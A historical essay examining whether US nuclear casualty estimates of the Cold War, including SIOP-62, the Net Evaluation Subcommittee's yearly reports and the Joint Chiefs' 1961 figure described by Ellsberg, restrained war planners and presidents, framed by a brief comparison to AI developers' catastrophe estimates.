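# Whether detailed nuclear casualty estimates restrained war planners, and what this suggests about estimates of AI catastrophe

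## How nuclear casualty estimates were made, and what counts as restraint

Throughout the Cold War, US officials calculated how many people their own nuclear weapons would kill. The totals ran to tens and then hundreds of millions, and most stayed secret for decades. The best known is a 1961 estimate by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon adviser, later said it came to roughly 600 million dead. Historians disagree about whether such estimates restrained anyone. The question has come up again because people who build artificial intelligence now give their own estimates of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe, and it is unclear whether doing so changes how they act.

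A casualty estimate is a calculation of how many people a given attack would kill or injure. Some documents use "casualties" for the dead alone, and others use it for the dead and injured together. For one hypothetical Soviet attack on US nuclear forces, *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) gives 13 to 34 million deaths but 25 to 64 million casualties.

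### Who wrote the war plan

From 1961 the US plan for general nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. Before that, several commands had planned their own strikes, often on the same targets. The largest command was the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the Air Force's long-range bombers and land-based missiles. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration gave the planning to a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in Omaha and put General Thomas Power, who already ran SAC, in charge.

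The target planning staff wrote the plan, which the Joint Chiefs and Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates approved on 2 December 1960. It took effect the following April as SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs would set the hour of attack and choose among 14 options, but only after receiving the president's authority, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy.

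Those at the meeting in Omaha approved the SIOP without having studied it, according to Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy. Burke told his officers in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that the plan had been approved on the strength of Power's presentation, and that the target list would not be available for several more days.

### From a target to a death toll

The casualty calculation began with a list of targets. Planners cut more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, then grouped these around 1,060 aim points because one weapon could often destroy several neighbouring installations. The list included military sites, cities and industry, a combination officials called the "optimum mix".

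Each target then needed damage criteria, which set a level of destruction and a probability of achieving it. Part of that probability was the chance that a weapon would arrive at all, for which Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75 percent. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that the planners may have sought as much as 97 percent for the first 200 aim points.

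Raising the chance of delivering at least one weapon from 75 to 97 percent can take more than twice as many bombers. If each bomber has a chance *p* of getting through, and the bombers succeed or fail independently, then *n* bombers deliver at least one weapon with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one half, two bombers give 75 percent and five give about 97. Burke complained that planners were working on the flat part of this curve, where each extra bomber adds little, and said that everyone at the meeting except the Air Force seemed to think the requirements were probably too high.

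To estimate deaths, an analyst uses the weapon's yield (its explosive energy) and height of burst to calculate the peak overpressure, the surge in air pressure from the blast, at each distance from the explosion. The analyst then takes the death rate for each level of overpressure from Hiroshima, applies these rates to a population map, and adds up the dead. Daugherty and colleagues, who built the first such model outside government, believed that virtually all official calculations worked this way. Blast distances grow roughly with the cube root of yield. A one-megaton weapon has about 67 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, so a given overpressure reaches about four times as far.

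Burst height also determines how much fallout there is. An explosion high in the air spreads its blast widely and sends most of its radioactivity into the upper atmosphere. One near the ground sucks up soil, and much of it comes down as radioactive dust downwind within a day. To estimate fallout deaths, an analyst needs the wind, the dose a person in the open would receive, a protection factor to divide that dose by (about 2.5 for a wooden house, 10 to 20 for a basement), and the lethal dose. Official estimates assumed that 450 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would kill half of those exposed within 60 days, but a later analysis of Hiroshima put the figure at 220.

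Casualty estimates also depend on when the counting stops. The official calculations that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed in 1979 stopped after 30 days, which left out later deaths from untreated injuries, hunger and cold. Even within that window, OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* found that estimates of deaths from an attack on US nuclear forces ranged from under 1 percent to 11 percent of the population. Much of the spread came from assumptions about shelter and how many weapons would burst on the ground.

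### A worked example with invented numbers

In an imaginary example, a city of 900,000 people has a factory at its centre, and a bunker lies in empty country some way off. A war plan assigns a one-megaton airburst to the factory and a ground burst to the bunker. Each weapon has a 75 percent chance of reaching its target.

The blast kills 90 percent of the 200,000 people living within 4 km of the factory, 40 percent of the 300,000 living between 4 and 8 km away, and 5 percent of the 400,000 living between 8 and 12 km away. If the weapon arrives, 320,000 people die. Multiplying that number by the 0.75 probability of arrival gives an expected toll of 240,000.

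Fallout from the strike on the bunker drifts over a farming district of 200,000 people, where the outdoor dose is 1,350 rads. Half the people have shelter with a protection factor of 3, so they receive 450 rads, which kills 50,000 of them. The other half have a protection factor of 10, receive 135 rads and survive. Allowing for the chance that the weapon doesn't arrive reduces the expected fallout deaths to 37,500. If the dose that kills half of those exposed is 250 rads instead of 450, nearly everyone in the poorer shelters dies and the fallout toll at least doubles.

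The count rises if it covers a longer period. Suppose 80,000 of the city's injured die within 60 days for lack of treatment, and hunger and cold kill another 100,000 people by the end of winter.

For a burning zone 12 km in radius, Daugherty and colleagues assumed that fire would kill everyone within 10 km and half of those between 10 and 12 km. On these assumptions, if 180,000 of the people in the outermost ring live within 10 km, 790,000 people in the city would die.

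| What the analyst counts (all figures invented) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Blast only, first day | 240,000 |
| Blast, fallout and untreated injuries, 60 days | 337,500 |
| The same, to the end of the first winter | 412,500 |
| Blast and fire in the city, first day | 592,500 |

The attack is the same in every row. Including fire multiplies the first-day toll by about two and a half. This is in line with the real calculation, in which the fire model of Daugherty and colleagues gave 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as the blast model for one-megaton airbursts over US targets.

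### The missing fires

Throughout the Cold War, US planners measured nuclear damage mainly by blast and largely left out fire. Lynn Eden of Stanford University made this omission famous in 2004 with her book *Whole World on Fire* and a magazine article, *City on Fire*. In the article, Eden argued that counting blast alone let planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed (Eden 2004). The omission raised the number of weapons a target seemed to require and lowered the number of people those weapons seemed likely to kill.

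*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) collects declassified papers that include objections to SIOP-62 from senior officials, among them Burke, Gates and Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, all within a few weeks of its approval. Burke also thought the damage criteria absurd, because damage that permanently shut down plants at Hiroshima would not have met them. The target planning staff was unmoved, and its June 1961 study concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur".

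Eden's explanation is that organisations work within a frame, which Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, describes as a settled view of what counts as a problem and what would count as a solution. The Air Force came out of the Second World War committed to precision bombing of particular structures. It hired experts on structures, and their good blast predictions made it natural to keep studying blast. In one 1953 test, the engineers made a house highly fire-resistant so that flames would not spoil their blast measurements. There was research on fire too, but the 1960s reports in Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* come largely from work for the Office of Civil Defense, which was concerned with protecting Americans, not choosing Soviet targets.

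The technical defence of leaving fire out of the estimates is that nobody could calculate its effects reliably. Blast from a given weapon is fairly predictable, while fire depends on weather, building materials and whatever else is there to burn. Zimmerman (2005), in *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review of Eden's book, pointed out that reliable methods for computing mass fires did not appear until the 1980s. He attributed the omission to ordinary government inertia and thought Eden was alleging a conspiracy. She had not alleged one, and she replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that she had argued vigorously against that kind of explanation.

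Apart from the question of conspiracy, the two are closer than their tone suggests. The remaining question is whether the ignorance was unavoidable. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent decades studying blast before turning to fire, thought it was avoidable. In *Book Review on Fire*, Brode (2005) wrote that structural engineers had shaped the early targeting method while no comparable fire experts took part, and that equal effort on fire might have changed the first plans. He was hardly neutral, as he acknowledged, but later events favour his view. In 1983 he and a colleague reported that fire predictions could be as reliable as blast predictions. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the target planning staff, still cancelled the research in the early 1990s. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden. By then, the difficulty of the calculations was a much weaker excuse for neglecting fire.

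I would not be the first reader to suspect money as well, but the evidence is mixed.

Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 1957 that a Pentagon study had found smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all their effects. According to his letter, which Burr reproduces in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. *New Evidence* opens with a 1980 remark by Admiral Roy Johnson, a former deputy director of the target planning staff, that overkill "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". Johnson was a Navy man talking about a rival service, so his view of its motives should be discounted somewhat. Hughes suggested instead that fire was too horrible to contemplate, but Eden's *Response to My Critics* (2006) reports that she had looked for such squeamishness in the military and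 found no particular sign of it.

A planner who must guarantee the destruction of a factory has a fair reason to leave out fire damage, since rain could put the fire out. But the same caution makes an estimated death toll too low, because it leaves out people who would probably die.

### Warning, score or budget request

Whether a high casualty estimate restrains anyone depends partly on how its readers want to use it. Daugherty and colleagues meant theirs as a warning and hoped that leaders who understood the toll would be less likely to seek the ability to strike first at the other side's weapons.

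Inside the government, officials could also use death tolls to compare how the two sides would fare in a war. In 1958 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that estimated the results of a US-Soviet war for the president, projected 50 million American dead and far more on the other side. Burr (2023) recounts that it still concluded the "balance of strength" would favour the United States. More often, deaths were a by-product of the analysis. OTA noted that in the studies behind its 1979 report, analysts specified the desired damage to military and economic targets and nearly always calculated deaths as a collateral result. Eden heard of a war plan briefing at which someone asked, "How many people do you kill?" The briefer replied that the subject was counter-military operations, and carried on.

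Damage criteria affect budgets because more targets and higher required probabilities of damage mean more weapons. Burke warned that the size of the target list would largely determine future force levels. The contents page of SAC's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) lists target selection, then damage criteria, then the stockpile that SAC wanted. A death toll can also help to defeat a request for weapons. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara rejected Air Force proposals for a first-strike force, telling Kennedy that the Soviet missiles that survived a first strike could still kill roughly 50 million Americans.

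### Four kinds of restraint, and the missing comparison

Restraint here means a change towards less destruction or less risk in one of four things:

- the plan, such as fewer targets or an option to spare cities;
- the forces bought, as in McNamara's refusal;
- the willingness to use them, including a president's private resolve never to give the order;
- negotiated limits, meaning arms control agreements.

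Restraint in using nuclear weapons, in building them and in choosing targets can change separately. A president may resolve never to fire while the arsenal grows, and a treaty may cap missiles without removing any city from the target list.

Finding a change is easier than showing that the estimate caused it. Showing the cause requires knowing what the same people would have done without the estimate, and no one can know what would have happened in 1962 if McNamara's memorandum had left out the death toll. He may have opposed the force already and picked the figure that made his case. The memorandum shows that he thought the number would persuade Kennedy, but not that it had persuaded McNamara himself. Timing helps a little, as does evidence that someone changed position after a briefing, but cost, rivalry between the services and growing Soviet strength were usually influencing decisions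 at the same time.

In one unusually clear case, fallout estimates changed the war plan because there was a limit they had to meet. The Joint Chiefs had set a fallout constraint, which limited the radiation that US weapons could cause in friendly, neutral or satellite countries. Burke reported that when drafts of SIOP-62 exceeded this limit at the chosen check points, planners changed the weapons and the means of delivery until the figures came down. For Soviet and Chinese cities, the declassified briefing gives no limit on deaths, only a level of destruction to achieve.

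Presidents Carter and Reagan both demanded less "collateral damage" (civilian casualties), and target planners wrote studies of it. The studies remain classified, and Burr writes that their impact is unknown.

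## The yearly estimates given to Eisenhower and Kennedy, 1953 to 1964

In May 1953, four months into Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, a secret group called the Special Evaluation Subcommittee reported to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, on what a Soviet nuclear attack would do to the United States. Military staffs had been estimating the effects of American bombing on the Soviet Union since the 1940s. But according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), those studies did not reach the president and left out what the Soviets could do in return.

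In November 1954, a second group estimated that an attack by about 1,000 Soviet bombers from high altitude in mid-1957 would kill 9.6 million people in industrial areas, or 4.4 million if people had left the cities first. Hydrogen bombs soon made such totals look small. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did not believe what he heard in 1955 about the new weapons' effects, and Burr writes that officials had to brief him again before he accepted the analysis.

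The permanent Net Evaluation Subcommittee dates from 1955. A general directed its staff of military officers and CIA analysts. Each year they invented a war a few years in the future, worked out the damage and presented the results to the president in person. From 1956 they also had to examine in detail what American weapons would do to the Soviet bloc. The declassified summaries give these death tolls, which leave out the injured:

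| Report | Who strikes first | American dead | Dead on the other side | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | USSR | 46 to 85 million, depending on the state of US air defences | No total declassified | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | USSR | 50 million | 196 million in the Sino-Soviet bloc after 30 days | "Balance of strength" with the US |
| 1959 | USSR | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the USSR | USSR worse damaged |
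| 1961 | USSR | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the USSR and 76 million in China after a month | Partly secret |
| 1962 | Each in turn | Millions | Millions | Net balance favours the US |
| 1963 | Each in turn | 63 to 134 million | About 140 million in the USSR | Neither side escapes severe damage |

The estimates in the table show no clear trend, because the scenario and the period over which deaths were counted changed from year to year. The recommendations hardly changed. The 1957 report called for better air defences, anti-missile systems, bombers and missiles on constant alert, hardened silos and fallout shelters, and later reports repeated the list. The officers who compiled the reports treated tens of millions of American deaths mainly as a reason to buy more weapons and defences.

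### The 1958 report

Eisenhower helped choose the attack that later dismayed him. The 1957 report aimed the American retaliation at military targets and described the blast and heat damage to nearby cities as a "bonus". National Security Council minutes record that Eisenhower met the subcommittee straight after that briefing to discuss what kinds of attack future reports should assume. For 1958, he told it to concentrate on paralysing the Russian nation at once and to include military targets only where they served that end.

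The resulting estimate describes a hypothetical war in 1961. Soviet forces explode 553 nuclear weapons on the United States, with a total yield of 2,186 megatons. Fires burn 169,000 square miles, and lethal radiation covers half the country at its widest extent. Of 179 million Americans, 50 million die and 9 million are sick or injured. Exposure and starvation then kill more. The figure for area burned is one of the few explicit mentions of mass fire in any of the summaries.

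In reply, 805 American bombers and 46 missiles attack every city in the bloc with more than 25,000 people. Moscow alone receives 100 megatons. The attack kills 71 million people at once. After 30 days the death toll is 196 million, out of 952 million people in the bloc, so nearly two thirds of the deaths come after the first day.

The subcommittee nevertheless concluded that the "balance of strength" would be on the American side. The nuclear forces and industry left at the end favoured the United States. Soviet output falls by 75 percent in the year after the attack, and the subcommittee thought the country would virtually cease to exist as a world power. Death rates alone would have made the conclusion harder to reach. The United States loses 28 percent of its population in the scenario and the bloc as a whole loses 21 percent, although the Soviet Union loses more than half, according to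 the Center for Public Integrity.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, told the Center for Public Integrity that this was an exercise in comparative destruction, in which losing a third of one's own people looks tolerable if the enemy loses half. He also said that officials used such analysis to justify a massive arsenal. The scenario greatly overstated the Soviet threat. It assumed that 234 warheads would arrive on ballistic missiles in 1961, when the Soviet Union turned out to have about ten missiles that could reach the United States.

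### From a complaint about cities to the optimum mix

Gerard Smith, who headed policy planning at the State Department, heard the briefing on 20 November 1958. Five days later he wrote to his superior, Christian Herter, questioning the morality of the planned attack and the amount of destruction it would cause.

Eisenhower's objection was narrower than Smith's. Smith was troubled by the attack as it stood, while Eisenhower mostly resisted a bigger one. He thought the planned attack would already destroy the Soviet will to fight, and that nobody could then go on to demand "a 100 per cent pulverization" of the country. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958), he said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. He also reminded the Joint Chiefs that the military had once been content with far fewer Soviet targets.

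The same meeting produced the follow-up study that shaped the war plan, but the minutes do not show that the death toll prompted it. Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, proposed the study as soon as the briefing ended, before the president had commented, and a draft of his remarks survives with the minutes. Gray wanted to know whether retaliating against military targets alone or against an "optimum mix" would better deter the Soviets. He linked this to an ongoing review of American war aims and did not mention the dead. Eisenhower called the study essential and gave the number of cities under attack as his reason.

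Defense Secretary Neil McElroy pushed in the other direction, pointing out that an attack on cities would leave the Soviets with missiles at dispersed, hardened bases. A plan that met both men's concerns would have to target cities and bases.

General Thomas Hickey, the subcommittee's new director, finished the study in October 1959. It was so secret that regular members of the subcommittee, among them the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, did not know of it. Hickey's staff compared three target lists: military only, cities and industry only, and the optimum mix. They preferred the mix. If the attack succeeded, it would:

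- destroy or neutralise most of the enemy's means of delivering nuclear weapons;
- wreck the main military and government control centres;
- cause casualties above 35 percent in the USSR and 15 percent in China;
- paralyse the war industries of both countries indefinitely.

The Joint Chiefs used a Soviet population of 217 million in 1961, and 35 percent of that is about 76 million people. It is unclear from the declassified wording whether "casualties" meant only the dead. More importantly, the figure was listed alongside the ruined factories and command posts as one of the results of a successful attack, not as a limit on casualties.

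The study added that such an attack would leave the United States in a position "from which to ultimately prevail". Official policy defined prevailing as surviving as a nation while the enemy lost the will and ability to fight. But Hickey's staff wrote that once the Soviets had long-range missiles as well as bombers, survival itself "might be doubtful". They proposed acquiring the means to destroy the missiles at their source and getting as much warning as possible.

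The Joint Chiefs disagreed about parts of the study but accepted the optimum mix, which became the basis of SIOP-62. The planners in Omaha also adopted the study's requirement of a 90 percent probability of achieving the specified damage, and often set a higher one. The study had a more traceable effect on the war plan than anything else the subcommittee wrote. The president's science adviser thought the resulting plan was excessive.

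### Eisenhower's alarm and his signature

George Kistiakowsky, the science adviser, went to Omaha in late 1960, while the target planning staff was still at work. The Navy had pressed for the visit because it feared that the Air Force would use the plan to justify more bombers and missiles. His assistant George Rathjens, one of two people who went with him, described the trip in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986).

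With time to spare at the end of a visit, Rathjens asked for an atlas and looked for a Soviet city that resembled Hiroshima. The plan assigned it four weapons: one of about four and a half megatons, roughly 300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and three backups of more than a megaton each. Rathjens thought the difference between a 50 and a 90 percent chance of destroying a given target hardly mattered for deterrence, but mattered a great deal to a service that wanted more weapons.

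The visitors told Eisenhower that there was a lot of overkill. Rathjens remembered Eisenhower as visibly upset and worried about General Power. Rathjens expected SAC to have a new commander within a week, but "nothing happened."

Rathjens was speaking a quarter of a century later, and admitted that he could not always separate what he had known at the time from what he had since read. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004) supports his description of the president's mood, citing a later account in which Eisenhower admitted that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". If launched preemptively and in full, SIOP-62 would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, including at least 130 cities.

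Eisenhower still approved the plan, in one of the last acts of his administration. Rathjens suggested that he did so because he had little time left in office and was not the sort of person to dismiss Power. A third possible explanation is that rejecting the plan would have brought back the separate, overlapping strikes it was meant to replace. His approval is evidence against the view that leaders go along with such plans because nobody has told them the consequences. He had heard the estimated death tolls every year, had sent his own adviser to inspect the targeting, and had the authority to order changes. Rathjens was sure he could have insisted on them.

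### Kennedy's first briefing

President Kennedy heard his first net evaluation on the morning of 20 July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. The imagined war began in the autumn of 1963 with Soviet submarines firing missiles at Strategic Air Command bases. The subcommittee wrote that the destruction would be "so vast as to practically defy accurate assessment", but estimated that up to 71 million Americans would be killed outright.

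Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the briefing "an awesome experience". In his 1990 memoir he recalled Kennedy turning to him, dismayed, and saying, "And we call ourselves the human race." Kennedy probably made the remark on this occasion, but the National Security Archive says only that it "may have been" made then. Another briefing that year, on the war plan itself, would have given him equal cause, as would the separate toll of roughly 600 million dead that Ellsberg later described.

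According to a note written for Vice President Lyndon Johnson by his military aide, Colonel Howard Burris, Kennedy asked at the July meeting whether anyone had assessed the damage that a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994), which published the note, took the meeting as evidence of a real plan to strike first. The National Security Archive rejects that reading because the subcommittee analysed hypothetical wars while others wrote the war plans, and because this report concerned a Soviet surprise attack. The Archive is right about the report, but Kennedy's question shows that a president could hear an appalling death toll and still ask about striking first.

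The immediate change was that fewer people could hear the estimates. Kennedy ordered those present not to disclose even the subject of the meeting, but 44 people had attended and a magazine reported on it that November. The following year, 11 people attended the briefing.

### The 1963 finding

In the summer of 1962 the subcommittee still thought the United States would come out ahead in a war, but a year later it no longer did. Kennedy's instructions for 1963 had asked for a series of simulated wars, with the emphasis on damage to the United States. The staff simulated one for each July from 1964 to 1968, first with the Soviets preempting and then with the Americans doing so.

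The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) used deaths as its main measure. It estimated that if the Soviets struck first in 1964, 409 of their weapons would arrive and kill 93 million Americans. For a Soviet first strike in 1968, the estimate rose to 134 million. If the United States preempted in 1964, only 108 Soviet weapons would arrive, but they would still kill 63 million.

Striking first therefore eliminated about three quarters of the incoming weapons but prevented only about a third of the deaths, because Soviet commanders in the simulation aimed their few remaining weapons at cities, where each killed more people. A general who knew the size of both arsenals might easily have got this wrong, so it took a casualty calculation to show it.

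The staff then imagined a much stronger United States, with enough missiles in 1968 to destroy all but 1 or 2 percent of the known Soviet ones, air defences that stopped 95 percent of the bombs, anti-missile systems around 23 cities, and blast shelters there for 34 million people. Even if the United States also fired first, they estimated that 51 million Americans would die.

Kennedy heard these results on 12 September 1963. He concluded the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage. General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, thought nuclear war was impossible as long as rational men were in charge. Rusk was less comfortable. He argued that if each side believed the other would never fire, one of them might be tempted to push too far.

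The subcommittee concluded in writing that current weapons could not reduce the damage to an acceptable level, and that the country therefore needed new offensive and defensive systems beyond those it was already developing. The officers who briefed Kennedy took the same death tolls he had seen as a reason to build more. In 1961, when McNamara asked Hickey to work out how many strategic missiles and bombers the country needed, the resulting study had also proposed new weapons, including an advanced Minuteman missile, a new Polaris and a supersonic low-altitude weapon launched from aircraft. McNamara's comptroller, Charles Hitch, judged the requirements exaggerated.

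The war plan kept its preemptive option in case leaders had early warning of a Soviet attack. A later change, under President Johnson, came closer to restraint. Officials revised the standing instructions that let commanders use nuclear weapons in some circumstances without a new presidential order, so that the instructions provided for a conventional response to a conventional attack. The National Security Archive attributes the revision to top officials' recognition of a stalemate. But the stalemate came from Soviet missiles, which officials could learn about from sources other than the yearly estimates.

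### How the subcommittee ended

After 1963 the subcommittee stopped producing annual estimates of deaths and turned to managing crises. In November 1963 it completed the government's first systematic study of how a nuclear war might be stopped once it began. A colonel who read a late draft said some readers might think it "makes the unreal seem possible".

The subcommittee's last study, in 1964, concerned a military crisis in Western Europe. The staff had interviewed American commanders there and found that allied forces were badly placed to stop a Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. This implied that McNamara's policy of relying more on conventional defence would be harder and more expensive than he had suggested. James Goodby, who worked on the study, remembered McNamara becoming "visibly angry" during the briefing. The next day McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee.

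McNamara gave a different reason in his memorandum of 23 December 1964. He wrote that Pentagon offices now did the same work better and that the subcommittee's contribution had become "marginal". Johnson agreed, and there was some real duplication. Goodby was recalling the episode 50 years later, and he inferred that McNamara disliked the military having its own route to the White House. Neither explanation involves the death tolls being unwelcome. But abolishing the subcommittee moved the estimates out of the White House and into the department whose forces and plans they were supposed to test.

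### Did the reports make presidents unwilling to use nuclear weapons?

*The End of Victory*, by the military historian Edward Kaplan (2022), makes the fullest argument that these reports mattered. Kaplan argues that they gave presidents key information for deciding what a war with the Soviet Union could achieve and what forces to build, through a decade of crises over Berlin, Cuba and the islands off China. In his account, the yearly death estimates gradually weakened the belief that anyone could win. Burr makes a looser argument. He describes death tolls that troubled officials, and presidents who grew strongly averse to using nuclear weapons as a taboo formed around them.

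The subcommittee's language changed from "prevail" in 1959 to no advantage for either side in 1963, which fits Kaplan's argument well. The dates of the presidents' own statements fit it less well. Kennedy's clearest rejection of a first strike was in December 1962, nine months before the stalemate briefing and only a few months after the subcommittee had told him that the balance would favour the United States. In a recorded conversation excerpted in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, he said he understood McNamara's position to be that a first strike would bring "an inordinate amount of damage". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on 26 January 1961, in McNamara's first week in office, a Pentagon study team told him that attacking Soviet forces could not be relied on to prevent unacceptable damage even if the United States went first.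 So the 1963 report probably confirmed a view that Kennedy had already acquired from someone else.

A simpler explanation is that presidents were deterred from attacking because the Soviets could hit back. This also explains why Kennedy's conclusion depended on the estimated American deaths rather than the Soviet ones, which stayed near 140 million throughout the 1963 report, regardless of who struck first or in which year. A president who holds back for this reason is protecting his own country, and has no particular motive to make the war plan kill fewer people on the other side.

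Kaplan could fairly answer that fear of retaliation requires some idea of what retaliation would do, and that the reports supplied it. But that fear seems to need little detail. McGeorge Bundy, who had prepared Kennedy for the 1963 briefing as his national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would see a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder. If that is right, the difference between 63 million dead and 93 million could not have changed a president's mind about starting a war. It could matter once he believed that the other side was about to attack, because he would then be comparing two wars, and striking first would appear to save lives. The 1963 calculation had most to add to that decision. Even there, Kennedy had listed attacking the Soviets if they seemed about to attack as the second purpose of the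 American build-up, and the option remained after he concluded that it offered no advantage.

Fear of retaliation poorly explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in wars against countries that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made this point central to her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argued that the United States held back in Korea, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War partly because its leaders had come to regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate, whatever the military case for them. The taboo had begun to form before the net evaluations began. In March 1953, two months before the first estimate, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

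The taboo may have made presidents reluctant to order a nuclear strike, but it did not stop them from preparing for one or threatening one. Eisenhower believed that a war with the Soviet Union would quickly become nuclear, and that as long as winning mattered "one could not be meticulous" about the means. In the 1960s senior officials still assumed that even a conventional attack on NATO could bring a nuclear response, and they rejected a promise of no first use, according to the National Security Archive. During the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy's administration put strategic forces one step short of a general war posture, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*.

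The yearly reports are least useful for studying the wars that Tannenwald thought most revealing, because they estimated the results of general war with the Soviet Union, not of a few bombs dropped on Korea or Vietnam. They came closest in 1962, when the imagined war began with a North Vietnamese invasion of South Vietnam and Laos and grew until both superpowers were striking cities. A president who took that scenario seriously had good reason to keep nuclear weapons out of a small war in Asia, but the reason was again what the Soviets might do to the United States.

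## The Joint Chiefs' 1961 estimate and Daniel Ellsberg's account of it

In the spring of 1961, a few months before Kennedy heard his first net evaluation, the White House aide Robert Komer showed Daniel Ellsberg a sheet of paper headed "For the President's Eyes Only". Ellsberg worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mostly by the Air Force, and spent much of that year on loan to the Secretary of Defense's office. Ten years later he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The sheet held the Joint Chiefs' answer to a question that Ellsberg had drafted and Komer had sent them in Kennedy's name a week earlier.

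Ellsberg (2009) recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that the Joint Chiefs were asked how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if they carried out their plans for general war. The answer was a graph of deaths over time. A straight line rose from 275 million deaths within hours of the attack to 325 million after six months, an arbitrary point at which the staff had stopped counting.

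That same morning Ellsberg drafted another question, asking how many people American weapons would kill in the whole world. About a week later Komer showed him a table with footnotes. It added:

- about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe;
- up to 100 million in Western Europe from fallout, depending on the wind;
- at least 100 million from fallout in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc and China, such as Finland, Austria, Afghanistan, India and Japan.

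Fallout from ground bursts on the submarine pens at Leningrad would have wiped out Finland. The separate estimates add up to between 525 and 625 million deaths, and Ellsberg has always given the total as roughly 600 million. That total excludes injuries and deaths from Soviet retaliation, which nobody had asked about.

### Why Ellsberg asked

Ellsberg expected the Chiefs to have no answer. In Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled that colonels he knew on the Air Force staff could tell him exactly how many targets and aircraft the plan involved, but they had never seen a total for the victims and were convinced that nobody had calculated one.

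Ellsberg hoped to use the Chiefs' answer against the plan. Earlier that month he had drafted new guidance for nuclear war planning, and he wanted to give the Secretary of Defense some bargaining power when pressing it on the Chiefs. Admitting that they had no estimate would embarrass them, and he expected any estimate they improvised to be so low that he could easily discredit it. He limited the original question to the Soviet Union and China so that the staff could not ask for more time to estimate deaths in Albania.

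Ellsberg had drafted the guidance before he saw the death toll, so the toll cannot have started his effort to change the plan. A short biography by UMass Amherst reverses the order. It merges the two replies into a single answer of 600 million and says Ellsberg turned to more flexible war plans after reading it.

The estimate probably affected Ellsberg most. He wrote that the graph had left him with a problem he had worked on for nearly half a century, which was how people no worse than anyone else could prepare to kill on that scale. There is little sign that the estimate moved anyone else. Ellsberg records no reaction from Kennedy, and it isn't certain that Kennedy read either reply, since assistants routinely handled papers meant for the president's eyes only. Ellsberg noted that Kennedy did not dismiss the Chiefs or order them to dismantle the forces.

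### What a quick answer shows

Ellsberg had assumed that the planners did not know what their plan would do. The reply persuaded him that they did. He concluded that people who could report such a total to a president without embarrassment would also carry out the plan if ordered to. But he called the planners "capable, conscientious and patriotic", and he drank beer with some of the colonels who worked on the plans.

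There is good evidence that someone had already estimated the casualties. The yearly net evaluations and Hickey's 1959 study had done so for the Soviet bloc. Ellsberg's 2017 book also describes a briefing on the war plan, taken from a memoir by John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended it. In the passage, which The Real News Network reprinted, a speaker shows a chart of Soviet deaths from fallout alone, rising over several weeks to 100 million. Another speaker shows a chart for China that levels off at 300 million. Both charts plotted deaths against time, as Ellsberg's graph did. Evidently, his friends on the Air Force staff had never seen such figures and mistakenly believed that none existed.

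But a fast answer mostly shows that the staff already had the data. On 13 June 1961, Defense Secretary McNamara sent the Joint Chiefs questions about a possible war over Berlin, and they replied on 26 June. They could give casualties for each country in Eastern Europe, down to 1,300 in Romania from an attack by the part of the force on constant alert. Asked about damage to American society, they wrote that no recent and generally accepted study existed, and that the results of the 1959 net evaluation were not available to them for this purpose. They knew more about enemy casualties than American ones because the war plan's calculations produced estimates of enemy casualties.

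The text accompanying the Chiefs' numbers is better evidence of their attitude than how fast they wrote it. One of the June questions was what would happen if the United States aimed more of its force at purely military targets. The Chiefs replied that this would spare Soviet society only a relatively small percentage of the damage. They warned that a large shift might leave the Soviet and Chinese economies able to keep supporting the war. In other words, they thought a plan that did much less damage to civilian life would be defective. This supports Ellsberg's view of the planning better than the graph does.

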